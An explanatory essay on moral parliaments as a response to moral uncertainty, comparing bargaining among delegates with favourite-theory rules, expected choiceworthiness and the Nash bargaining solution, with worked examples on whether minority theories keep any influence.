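# Moral parliaments: does bargaining among moral theories protect minority values?

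## What is a moral parliament, and what problem does it address?

A moral parliament is one of several methods for deciding how to act when a person is unsure which moral theory is correct, a problem philosophers call moral uncertainty. She imagines an assembly of delegates representing every theory she finds at all plausible, with each theory's share of the delegates matching how probable she thinks it is. The delegates bargain, then vote, and she does what they decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord, a colleague at Oxford.

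### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a woman, Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry for dinner. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Even if she knew all the relevant facts, she still wouldn't know what to order, because she is unsure which of four moral views is right. She gives 40% probability to a form of utilitarianism (the view that one should bring about as much welfare as possible) that counts only human welfare. She gives 30% to a form that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to a form that counts all animals, including clams, and 20% to an absolute prohibition on eating pork.

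These percentages are Kira's credences, the probabilities she gives to each theory being true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, compare this sort of doubt with doubt about the weather. Someone who carries waterproofs all day under a clear sky made the wrong choice in one sense, but in another sense she chose well if rain was likely enough when she packed. Philosophers of moral uncertainty want to judge moral choices in this second sense, by asking what it makes sense for Kira to order given her doubts, whichever theory is true.

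According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Catholic theologians argued over the question in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The more permissive Jesuits allowed an act if, for instance, the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Sustained modern work began only around 2000.

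Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden have argued that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts, but not on her beliefs about morality. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) respond in *Moral Uncertainty* with another dinner example. Jane would enjoy the foie gras and the vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto isn't the worse choice on any view she takes seriously, but the foie gras is on one of them. If Jane would be making some kind of mistake in ordering the foie gras, her moral doubts do affect what she should do. I find no gap in the example, but it is an easy case because one dish is at least as good as the other on every view, and Kira has no such dish.

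### Two simple rules

Kira could follow the favourite-theory rule and act on whichever theory she finds most probable. That is the human-centred one, so she orders the pork pie. The rule requires hardly any arithmetic and no comparison between theories.

But the rule's verdict depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in egoism, the view that one should serve only one's own interests. If she divides her 90% evenly among ten varieties of utilitarianism, each gets 9%, egoism becomes her favourite theory, and the rule can require an act that she is 90% sure is wrong.

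Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed counting two theories as versions of the same theory only if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this makes matters worse. Someone might be almost certain of prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but unsure exactly how much more. Under the proposal, she has 98 prioritarian theories at 1% each, and utilitarianism, at 2%, outranks each of them. Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 because it can lead an agent through a sequence of choices that is worse, according to every theory she has any credence in, than another sequence open to her.

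Kira could instead follow the favourite-option rule and order the dish most likely to be permissible. The pork pie has a 40% chance of being permissible and the curry 30%. The linguine has a 50% chance, because the view that counts pigs but not clams recommends it and the pork prohibition allows it, so she orders the linguine. Splitting one of her theories into ten wouldn't change this, as long as all ten agree on which dishes are permissible.

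Neither this rule nor the favourite-theory rule accounts for stakes. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent with 51% credence in a theory on which option A is fine and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is fine. Both rules pick A because the agent's credence in the first theory is two percentage points higher. In a second case, the agent is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Her first option is fine if it doesn't and extremely wrong if it does. Her second is extremely wrong if it doesn't and fine if it does. Her third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems like a sensible hedge, but neither rule can select it because no theory she believes in ranks it first.

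### Weighing the stakes

To take account of stakes, one needs a measure of them. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, given as a number where the theory allows it. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across theories, each theory weighted by the agent's credence in it:

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

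Here pᵢ is the agent's credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. Newberry and Ord give no numbers for Kira's dinner, but invented ones will show how the rule works.

| | Only humans count (40%) | Pigs count too (30%) | All animals count (10%) | No pork (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 3 | −20 | −20 | −100 | −26.8 |
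| Linguine with clams | 2 | 2 | −20 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Lentil curry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The curry's score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and Kira orders it. Theories with 70% of her credence rank the linguine slightly above the curry, but the theory with 10% ranks the linguine far below, which is enough for the curry to win. Newberry and Ord also expect MEC to favour the curry.

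The main argument for MEC is that people already handle factual uncertainty this way. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. They give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been otherwise, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to ten cents for the bet.

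Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call MEC the most popular rule in the field, but they doubt the analogy with gambling. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but there is no obvious common unit for comparing a broken prohibition with a lost pleasure.

If we divide every number in the table's "all animals count" column by four, that theory still ranks the dishes in the same order, with the gaps between them in the same proportions, so the theory itself hasn't changed. But the linguine now scores 0.9 and the curry about 0.7, and Kira changes her order. MEC therefore needs an intertheoretic comparison, which is a common scale for comparing the stakes of one theory with those of another. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the difficulty with a train about to hit five people. A bystander can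 stop it by pushing one person in front of it, which utilitarianism requires and Kantian ethics forbids. MEC cannot give the bystander an answer without a way to compare how bad it is to let the five die according to utilitarianism with how bad it is to kill the one according to Kantian ethics.

One partial repair is to find something that two theories both value. Kira's three utilitarian views all count her own enjoyment, which is why the curry is worth 1 in all three columns. Once she fixes that unit, she can no longer shrink one column by itself. The −100 under the pork prohibition has no such shared unit. Another partial repair is to give every theory an equal say by rescaling its numbers. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal for all theories in each choice, but then the exchange rate between two theories shifts from one choice to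 the next. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would give every theory's numbers the same variance over all possible options, which requires a non-arbitrary way to weight infinitely many options. Some theories also supply no numbers at all. A Kantian, for example, sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and has no view on how many lies would be as bad as a murder.

Even with a common scale, MEC faces the charge of fanaticism, because a theory with enormous stakes can determine the choice no matter how little credence the agent has in it.

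### Bostrom's proposal

The moral parliament first appeared, briefly and informally, on the blog Overcoming Bias on 1 January 2009. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, starts with a set of mutually exclusive moral theories and a probability for each. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Bostrom has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes (proportional chances voting), so that a bloc with 51% has reason to bargain with the other 49%. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

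Bostrom gives the example of a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of happiness, and 90% in egoism. In a parliament of a hundred delegates, the ninety egoists get their way most of the time. The ten utilitarians give up influence on issues they care little about in exchange for concessions on the few they think especially important. Bostrom suggests that this person might give part of her income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) and otherwise live completely selfishly.

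Wherever the two theories conflict, the favourite-theory and favourite-option rules both follow egoism, so she gives nothing. Under MEC, how much she gives depends on the exchange rate between her own comfort and everyone else's happiness, and at many rates she would have to give away nearly all she has. The parliament reaches a result somewhere in between without using an exchange rate. Each delegate has to know which issues matter most to their own theory, but not how the two theories compare.

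The way theories are counted doesn't cause trouble either. Newberry and Ord point out that ninety utilitarian delegates who agree on an issue cast the same ninety votes whether they sit as one party or as ten. They also describe the older rules as parliaments with unusual rules for making decisions. The favourite-theory rule gives the largest party absolute power. Under the favourite-option rule, delegates vote for every option they approve of, and under MEC they score each option and the highest total wins. Delegates can't make deals under either of these last two rules, and Bostrom and Ord's proposal adds that ability.

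Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor", which he and Ord did not think was literally and exactly correct, and described it as "a bit under-determined". The second warning matters more than its mild wording suggests. The donation to existential-risk research is a guess about what a hundred imaginary people would agree to, and nothing in the post determines whether it would be 1% of the person's income or 40%.

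Twelve years later, Newberry and Ord still call the parliament underspecified and treat it as a family of proposals. One has to choose a voting method, who puts options on the agenda, and whether the parliament decides about a single dinner, dinners in general, or a whole life at once. The last choice matters a great deal for a small party, since ten delegates facing one yes-or-no question have no other votes to trade. To get a definite answer, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and use the Nash bargaining solution, a formula from economics, to work out what deal the theories would strike.

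### Two kinds of minority

The ten utilitarians in Bostrom's example represent a minority theory, meaning one in which the agent has low credence. Protecting them means giving their theory some influence over what she does. "Protecting minority values" could also mean protecting the values of people who are few or have little power, so that they can count on others not to override what they care about. A parliament might protect one kind of minority well and the other badly.

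A theory's share of seats can differ from its share of supporters in society because seats are allocated by the agent's credence. A religion with a million followers has no delegate in her parliament if she is certain that it is false, while a theory that she thought up last week and has told nobody about may have ten. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a study of how people respond to the moral certainty of others, makes the same distinction. Its review of the philosophical work notes that moral uncertainty concerns competing views held by a single agent, and leaves open how to respond to other people's confidence in a public dispute.

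Writers sometimes conflate credence in a moral theory with the share of people who back it, and some do so on purpose. In *Accounting for Context*, which is about fitting the behaviour of AI systems to human values, Szabo and Modgil (2026) use credence as a proxy for that share. If half a population prefers a rule-based evaluation of some act and half a utilitarian one, each theory gets 0.5. They note that the same number could instead express one individual's confidence. The formulas work equally well on either reading, but the meaning of the number changes. If only 3% of people in a survey back a view, that doesn't show the view is probably false. A parliament built on such shares also needs someone to decide whom to survey.

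In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is giving away her life savings and is evenly torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which opposes bringing new people into existence. She should fund a fertility programme according to the first theory and contraception according to the second. If she splits the money, the two gifts cancel out. Both theories rank malaria nets above that result, so the imaginary delegates who represent them should agree on nets. Ord had earlier defended the same bargain between two real people with opposed views, calling it moral trade.

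The deal is the same in both versions, but the parties' positions differ. A real anti-natalist has her own savings and can refuse a bad offer. Jane's anti-natalist delegate owns nothing and would lose its seat if Jane lost all credence in the view, whereas the real anti-natalist would still have her money and her convictions. Conversely, someone wholly certain of a theory that requires tolerance has no use for a parliament, but her neighbours' values may still be quite safe with her.

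## What happens when the delegates vote?

In Bostrom's proposal, the delegates bargain and then vote, but Greaves notes in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that the proposal doesn't specify how they do either. Newberry and Ord tentatively specify both procedures, using proportional chances voting.

Each motion poses a question, such as what Kira should have for dinner, and lists the options that common sense would suggest. The delegates can negotiate by trading votes on one motion for votes on another, proposing new options, or agreeing to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote for one option. As in Bostrom's version, the delegates believe that a proportional lottery will pick the winner, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

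Political theorists have defended such lotteries for real groups. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and a single ballot drawn at random decides the outcome. Saunders is especially concerned with societies that have a permanent minority, which majority rule can leave with no influence. Newberry and Ord add a round of bargaining before the vote. They avoid the standard name "random dictator" because the winning ballot may name a compromise that many delegates negotiated.

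Under a lottery, ten hostile votes mean a 10% risk of an outcome the majority may hate, so the majority should be willing to concede something to remove that risk. But a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost nobody supports, so Newberry and Ord have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome without actually holding one.

### Kira's parliament

Kira's parliament has 40 human-centred delegates, 30 who also count pigs, 10 who count all animals and 20 who forbid pork. The last three groups, sixty delegates in all, strongly oppose the pork pie. Only the ten all-animals delegates strongly oppose the linguine with clams. Nobody strongly opposes the lentil curry, although few would rank it first. Newberry and Ord expect delegates to bargain votes away from the dishes they strongly oppose, which leaves the curry, but they admit that the case lacks the detail for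 a formal verdict.

The reasoning shows who would want to bargain, but not what they could offer. Kira enjoys the curry least, so the forty human-centred delegates rank it last and prefer any lottery that gives another dish a chance to the certainty of curry. To get them to agree to the curry, the other delegates have to offer them votes on some other motion.

If the parliament is deciding only this dinner, the linguine may well beat the curry. Suppose that without a deal, the twenty pork-prohibition delegates split evenly between the linguine and the curry, because they don't mind which of the two wins. The pie and the linguine then get 40 votes each and the curry gets 20. Using the invented numbers from the MEC example, but with the linguine worth 2.8 to the human-centred delegates instead of 2, those delegates expect 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.52 from the lottery. If they join the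 pig-counting and pork-prohibition delegates in backing the linguine, it has 90 votes and they expect 0.9 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.62. All three parties gain from this deal, and Kira eats the clams even though the only ten delegates who care about clams object. The curry is likely to win if those ten have something else to trade, which depends on how much the parliament decides in one sitting.

### A majority of sixty

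Newberry and Ord say that their procedure resists the tyranny of the majority. An example with invented numbers shows how far this is true. Sixty delegates represent one theory and forty represent another. Each side values its own favourite option at 1 and the other side's favourite at 0.

| | Majority (60 delegates) | Minority (40 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| What each side expects from the lottery if there is no deal | 0.6 | 0.4 |
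| Result when a compromise is worth 0.7 to each side | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Result when the only compromise is worth 0.5 to each side | 1 | 0 |

Both sides prefer the compromise, worth 0.7 to each, to what they expect from the lottery, so they agree on it and it wins. This helps the minority, because a majority that knew the real rule would have chosen its own favourite and left the minority with nothing. With these payoffs, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt get the same compromise from the Nash bargaining solution for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

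When the compromise is worth only 0.5, the minority would accept it, but the majority expects 0.6 from the lottery and refuses. Everyone then votes for their own favourite, the majority wins by 60 to 40, and the minority gets 0. A real lottery would have picked the minority's favourite in 40% of such cases.

So the procedure protects a minority only when the majority likes some compromise nearly as much as its own favourite. The larger the majority, the better the compromise has to be. Ninety delegates would switch to it together only if it was worth more than 0.9 to them.

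Heitzig and Simmons, in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, measure a group's effective power by the chance of winning that it can guarantee to an option of its choice. Forty voters in a hundred have 40% of the power if a randomly drawn ballot decides the winner, but none if the option with the most votes wins and the other sixty vote together. The minority in the hidden-count parliament has no effective power either, although its delegates believe they have 40%.

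Heitzig and Simmons point out that a random ballot by itself gives voters no reason to choose a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice. Suppose the two sides in the illustration have agreed to vote for the option worth 0.7. If only the minority breaks the agreement and votes for its own favourite, it expects 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82. If only the majority does so, it expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. Each side does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other side does. But if both break it, the majority expects 0.6 and the minority 0.4, instead of the 0.7 each would get by keeping it.

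Heitzig and Simmons solve this with conditional commitments. Voters state how many dissenters they would tolerate before withdrawing their support from a compromise, and their votes move to it only if enough other votes do. If a delegate pulled out, everyone else's votes would return to their favourites too, so the delegate would gain nothing. Newberry and Ord could add a rule that deals are binding, but they don't state one.

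### Trading votes

A minority can also trade votes across motions. In 2014, members of the web forum LessWrong tried to work out the details of the parliament together in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. One member reasoned that if every vote adds to an option's chance of winning, a delegate should give up her votes on all other issues to get votes on the issue she cares about most. This member expected the delegates to swap votes one for one.

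At that rate, the ten utilitarians in Bostrom's example get nothing. Suppose they and the ninety egoists face two motions, one on whether to donate and one on how the agent spends her evenings. The donation matters ten times as much as the evenings to the utilitarians, and the reverse holds for the egoists. The utilitarians trade their ten votes on the evenings for ten egoist votes in favor of the donation. They believe this raises the donation's chance of passing from 10% to 20%, and the egoists are also pleased with the trade. But the donation loses 80 to 20, and the utilitarians lose the other motion as well.

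To win the vote on the donation, the utilitarians need 41 egoist votes in exchange for their ten votes on the evenings. The egoists would still gain from that trade, because they value those ten votes more than their 41 votes on the donation. But the utilitarians have no reason to insist on 41, since they don't know that 51 votes would decide the outcome. Whether the agent donates therefore depends on how many votes the two sides agree to trade, which the procedure doesn't specify.

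If a motion has only two options and the delegates have nothing else to trade, they can't take stakes into account. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* gives an example in which option A is vastly worse than option B according to one theory, but a tiny bit better according to another theory that is slightly more probable. The parliament chooses A. The favourite-theory rule makes the same mistake, and Greaves finds that the bargaining version is no better at registering relative stakes when there are only two options.

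Forum members suggested having the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up. Another idea was to add dummy motions that never take effect, so that the delegates who care most have votes to trade. Someone making a single grave decision on her deathbed would need one of these devices. Dividing resources in proportion to credence faces a similar problem in Kaczmarek and colleagues' trolley case, where the agent either pushes a man onto the track or doesn't. The moral marketplace, a rival scheme, uses lottery tickets to address it.

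### Delegates who don't know the rules

Bostrom left out the real lottery so that the agent wouldn't have to act at random. Newberry and Ord concede that the members of a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time. We can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do. We could also stipulate that they report their preferences honestly, although people can gain by misreporting theirs under most voting systems.

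The deception wrongs nobody, since the delegates don't exist, but it affects what the parliament can justify. Suppose Kira follows its decisions because she thinks they are fair bargains among the views she finds plausible. Then it matters that the delegates wouldn't agree to these bargains if they knew the rules. The majority in the illustration accepts 0.7 when it could have had 1. When the compromise is worth only 0.5, the minority relies on a 40% chance it doesn't have.

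Kira could instead follow the parliament because its decisions seem sensible. The false belief is then just part of a formula, and using it isn't underhand. But she has to judge the formula by its results, including the case where 40 of 100 delegates get nothing.

A commenter on *resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the hidden count "a bit too ad hoc" and thinks it gives up much of the appeal of random voting. The post describes the sortition model, which uses a real lottery. Someone with 20% credence in Kantianism, 30% in virtue ethics and 50% in utilitarianism follows each theory in that share of her decisions, chosen at random.

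The post argues that choosing a theory by lottery has a serious problem. Suppose one theory permits punching someone and also permits not punching him, while every other theory forbids the punch. If the lottery selects the permissive theory, the agent may throw the punch, although no theory ranks it above holding back. The commenter replies that bargaining would fix this, because delegates who don't care about a decision can trade their votes to those who do.

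Even with bargaining, a real lottery also risks an outcome that almost every delegate finds appalling. If no deal is available, the delegate for a theory with 1% credence decides the outcome one time in a hundred, whatever the other 99 think of it. Any lottery that guarantees a minority theory some real influence carries this risk.

The hidden count carries a similar risk, because a small party can win when the majority splits its votes. The agent with ninety utilitarian delegates, in ten varieties, and ten egoists has no problem while the utilitarians all vote alike. But if each variety favours a slightly different charity, each charity gets nine votes, keeping the money gets ten, and the egoists win. The utilitarians could have prevented this by uniting behind one charity, but they see no need to because they believe the egoists have a 10% chance of winning however the other votes are divided.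 The agent then does something she is 90% sure is wrong, which was the original complaint against the favourite-theory rule.

Replies in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggest several fixes. The delegates could approve as many options as they like. They could eliminate options round by round, forgetting each round once it ended. Or the parliament could vote on only two options at a time.

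### Voting in a circle

Voting on two options at a time leads to the Condorcet paradox. Newberry and Ord give an example with three theories, each with a third of the delegates.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Best | Worst | Second |
| Option B | Second | Best | Worst |
| Option C | Worst | Second | Best |

In a vote between A and B, the delegates for theories 1 and 3 choose A, which wins with two thirds of the votes. B beats C by the same margin, with the votes of the delegates for theories 1 and 2, and C beats A with those of the delegates for theories 2 and 3. Negotiation doesn't help, because a vote between two options leaves no room for a compromise. A single vote on all three options ends in a tie, with a third of the votes for each.

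The agent's choices are therefore inconsistent, and she can lose money as a result. Suppose she starts with C and can pay a small fee to swap it for B. Two thirds of her delegates approve. She then pays to swap B for A, and then A for C, and two thirds approve each time. She now has C again but has paid three fees. If losing money is worse according to every theory, then she should have kept C according to every theory, even though she followed her parliament at each step.

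Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect and note that the favourite-option rule shares it. MEC avoids the problem as long as the scale for comparing theories stays fixed, because each option then has a single score, and ranking options by score can't produce a cycle. But Newberry and Ord also cite a result by Nick Beckstead that any way of handling uncertainty is either reckless in the way fanaticism is, too timid, or inconsistent from one choice to the next. They conclude that some inconsistency is almost unavoidable if a method is to avoid fanaticism.

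A different voting rule can reduce the problem. Tarsney (2019) recommends choosing from the "uncovered set", which excludes an option only if another one defeats it in an especially strong sense. None of the three options in the table is excluded, so the agent may choose any of them when all three are available. When only two are available, the majority still decides, so her choices between pairs again form a circle.

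### Is every rule a parliament?

Newberry and Ord recast the older rules as parliaments with other voting systems, but the rules keep their difficulties. Under the favourite-theory rule, the largest party holds all the power, so someone has to decide which delegates belong to the same party. This is the old problem of how to count theories. Under MEC, the delegates score the options, so someone has to decide, for example, whether they all report honestly on a common scale or each give 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best, which is the old problem of intertheoretic comparison.

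The second scoring rule gives the same results as the hidden-count parliament in both cases of the sixty–forty example. The majority's favourite scores 60 points. A compromise worth 0.7 to everyone scores 70 and wins, while one worth 0.5 scores 50 and loses. The minority therefore does no better by negotiating under a false belief than it would if the scores were simply added up.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that if every rule can be a parliament, the idea may add little, but they argue that at least some parliaments differ from every version of MEC. Suppose two theories each value their own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, and a compromise is worth 0.45 to both. MEC can never select the compromise, because whatever weights it gives the theories, one favourite scores at least half of the total weight and the compromise scores only 45% of it. A parliament could select it, and some people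 will think it should if each favourite is barely tolerable according to the other theory.

But the parliament with the hidden count wouldn't select this compromise in a single vote. The two sides' expectations from the lottery always add up to 1, and the compromise gives them a total of only 0.9, so at least one side would lose by agreeing and would refuse. To reach such compromises, the delegates would need a different procedure or other motions to trade on.

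Choosing that procedure may be very hard. MEC can copy the standard way of handling factual uncertainty, but the moral parliament borrows from politics, where there is no comparable agreement. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and mathematicians have proved that every voting method has at least one important defect. Newberry and Ord suspect that specifying the moral parliament in full may be roughly as hard as working out the ideal form of government, though they regard this as a challenge and not a refutation. Bostrom, in a comment reprinted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, had already said that he and Ord had no rule for who sets the agenda, and that they wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but had not fully worked out how.

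Unlike the founders of a state, the designer of an imaginary parliament can make its members honest, bound by their promises and ignorant of the rules. She still needs a reason for each of these choices. When the sides can't agree on a compromise, forty delegates in a hundred have a 40% chance of winning if she draws one ballot at random, but no chance if she counts the ballots and the majority wins.

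## What happens when the delegates bargain?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the hidden count with the Nash bargaining solution, which determines the deal. Nobody has to deceive the delegates, because the formula assumes they know the rules and one another's preferences.

### The formula

All the delegates for a theory act together as one player. The players bargain over the agent's options, which include lotteries. If she can donate her savings or keep them, she can also toss a coin to decide. With two theories, every option is a point on a graph, with one axis for its choiceworthiness on each theory. The set of points has to be bounded, so that choiceworthiness can't rise or fall without limit. It also has to be convex, which means the straight line between any two points in the set lies inside it. Lotteries guarantee this, since the lotteries between two options fill the line between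 them, with a coin toss at the midpoint.

The players agree on the option a that maximizes this product:

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here uᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to theory i, measured by comparing the option with gambles. On a scale from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, a compromise is worth 0.7 if, according to theory i, it is as good as a 70% chance of the best option and a 30% chance of the worst. The disagreement point dᵢ is the value of having no deal according to theory i, so uᵢ(a) − dᵢ is the theory's gain from option a. The exponent pᵢ is the agent's credence in theory i. An option is eligible only if uᵢ(a) is at least dᵢ for every theory.

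There is no fact about what imaginary negotiators would get if their talks broke down, so the modeller must choose the disagreement point. One simple choice is each theory's worst outcome among the available options. In the sixty–forty example with a compromise worth 0.7 to each side, both disagreement points are 0. The compromise scores 0.7^0.6 × 0.7^0.4 = 0.7. A lottery with a 60% chance of the majority's favourite and a 40% chance of the minority's scores 0.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4, or about 0.51. Each favourite by itself scores 0 because one side gains nothing from it.

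### Why multiply the gains?

The formula is adapted from one by the mathematician John Nash, whose paper *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) describes Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. In Nash's solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Measured in each man's own units, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap has a higher product. If Bill gave only the book for the same three things, he would gain 18 and Jack would gain nothing. The total gain would be higher, at 18 instead of 17, but adding Bill's units to Jack's has no clear meaning.

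*Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) explains that many economists think it is meaningless to say that Sarah received more utility than Jordi. On that view, the size of each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, so halving one person's unit shouldn't change a good solution. Halving Jack's unit doubles all his numbers and therefore the product for every swap, so the same swap still has the highest product. But the swap with the highest total could change.

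Independence from units is one of four conditions that Nash places on a solution. The others are:

- If another available deal is better for both players, they don't choose this one.
- If the situation looks the same when the players trade places, they gain equally. Nash takes this to express equal bargaining skill.
- If the players would choose a deal from a large set of options, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. Philosophers call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

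Nash proves that only the product rule meets all four conditions. He first chooses units so that the deal with the largest product gives each player a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that total more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger square set that is symmetric between the players and has no deal with gains totaling more than 2. From that larger set, the players must choose (1, 1), since it is the only deal that gives them equal gains without waste. They must also choose it from the original set, by the condition on smaller sets.

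Nash's formula has no exponents, so all players have equal power. If we drop his symmetry condition, his other three conditions allow unequal exponents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set each theory's exponent equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The conditions don't require this choice, which is the same stipulation Bostrom makes when he gives each theory seats in his parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in it.

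Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the result, because each theory's exponent is its credence. Ten copies of utilitarianism with 9% credence each contribute ten factors of x^0.09, which multiply to x^0.9, the same as one theory with 90% credence. Nash's original formula weights all players equally, so the same split would give utilitarianism ten factors of x instead of one.

The formula also works for the ten varieties of utilitarianism that each favour a slightly different charity. Under the hidden count, they split their ninety votes and lost to ten egoists. If keeping the money is worth nothing to the utilitarians and no donation is worth anything to the egoists, the Nash solution has the agent donate with 90% probability, however the utilitarians settle their differences over charities.

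### What a small theory gets

Maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing the sum of its logarithms:

p₁ log(u₁(a) − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂(a) − d₂) + … + pₙ log(uₙ(a) − dₙ)

This resembles expected choiceworthiness, except that it uses the logarithm of each theory's gain. For a given theory, raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. As a gain shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls without limit. So if any option puts every theory above its disagreement point, the solution does too, even when some of the theories have very little credence. The size of each theory's gain depends on the options.

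Suppose there are only two options, each the favourite of one theory, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome. If the agent chooses the first theory's favourite with probability q, the theories gain q and 1 − q. Where p is the agent's credence in the first theory, the sum p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) is largest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so q = p. The solution is therefore a lottery that gives each option a probability equal to the agent's credence in the theory that favours it. A theory with 40% credence gets its favourite with 40% probability, whereas the hidden count would give it no chance.

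The lottery doesn't reflect how serious the disagreement is. Greaves considers someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally better than refraining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. Under MEC, she would probably refrain. Under the bargaining model, she eats meat with 90% probability. The theory with 10% credence gets exactly a 10% chance of deciding what she does, but she probably still does something seriously wrong by that theory's standards, for a marginal benefit.

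A third option can improve the outcome. If we add the compromise from the sixty–forty example, the options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to the two theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that the compromise then wins for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7.

We can see why by moving probability q from the compromise to the likelier theory's favourite. That theory then gets 0.7 + 0.3q, and its rival gets 0.7(1 − q). If the agent's credence in the likelier theory is p, starting to move probability raises the sum of logarithms only if 0.3p/0.7 is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 0.7. Above 0.7, the best value of q is (p − 0.7)/0.3. The following table compares the result with MEC on the same scale.

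| Credence in the likelier theory | Nash solution | Worth to likelier theory | Worth to its rival | MEC's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | The compromise | 0.7 | 0.7 | The compromise |
| 80% | Likelier theory's favourite with probability 1/3, otherwise the compromise | 0.8 | 0.47 | Likelier theory's favourite |
| 90% | Likelier theory's favourite with probability 2/3, otherwise the compromise | 0.9 | 0.23 | Likelier theory's favourite |
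| 99% | Likelier theory's favourite with probability 29/30, otherwise the compromise | 0.99 | 0.02 | Likelier theory's favourite |

At 90% credence, the Nash solution is worth about (0.9, 0.23). No single option is worth that, so the agent has to hold a lottery over two options. The likelier theory's favourite has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.9 and the compromise has 0.7, so MEC picks the favourite and the other theory gets nothing, as it would under the hidden count.

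The Nash solution therefore brings back the real lottery that Bostrom left out. The agent can't keep the formula and forbid lotteries, because each extreme option scores 0 and the compromise would then win at any credence short of certainty. If the two extreme options were the only ones, both would score 0 without lotteries, and the formula wouldn't rank one above the other.

### Stakes without a common scale

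The formula never compares a unit of choiceworthiness on one theory with a unit on another, so it can't account for a decision mattering more according to utilitarianism than according to egoism. But a decision may also be far more important than usual according to one theory and less important than usual according to another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call such differences intratheoretic, and the Nash solution can take them into account when there are more than two options.

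Suppose Bostrom's ten utilitarians and ninety egoists must decide the same two issues, the donation and the agent's evenings. Each side gets 11 points if it wins both issues, 10 if it wins only the issue it cares about more, and 1 if it wins only the other. If they bargain over both issues together, they can agree that the agent will donate and spend her evenings as she likes, which gives each side 10 of its 11 possible points.

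By the same reasoning as in the three-option case, a compromise worth 10/11 to both sides wins if the agent's credence in the likelier theory is at most 10/11, or about 91%. Her credence in egoism is 90%, so she donates. Bostrom guessed that the delegates would make this bargain. Here it follows from a formula, but only with these invented numbers and only if the two issues come up together.

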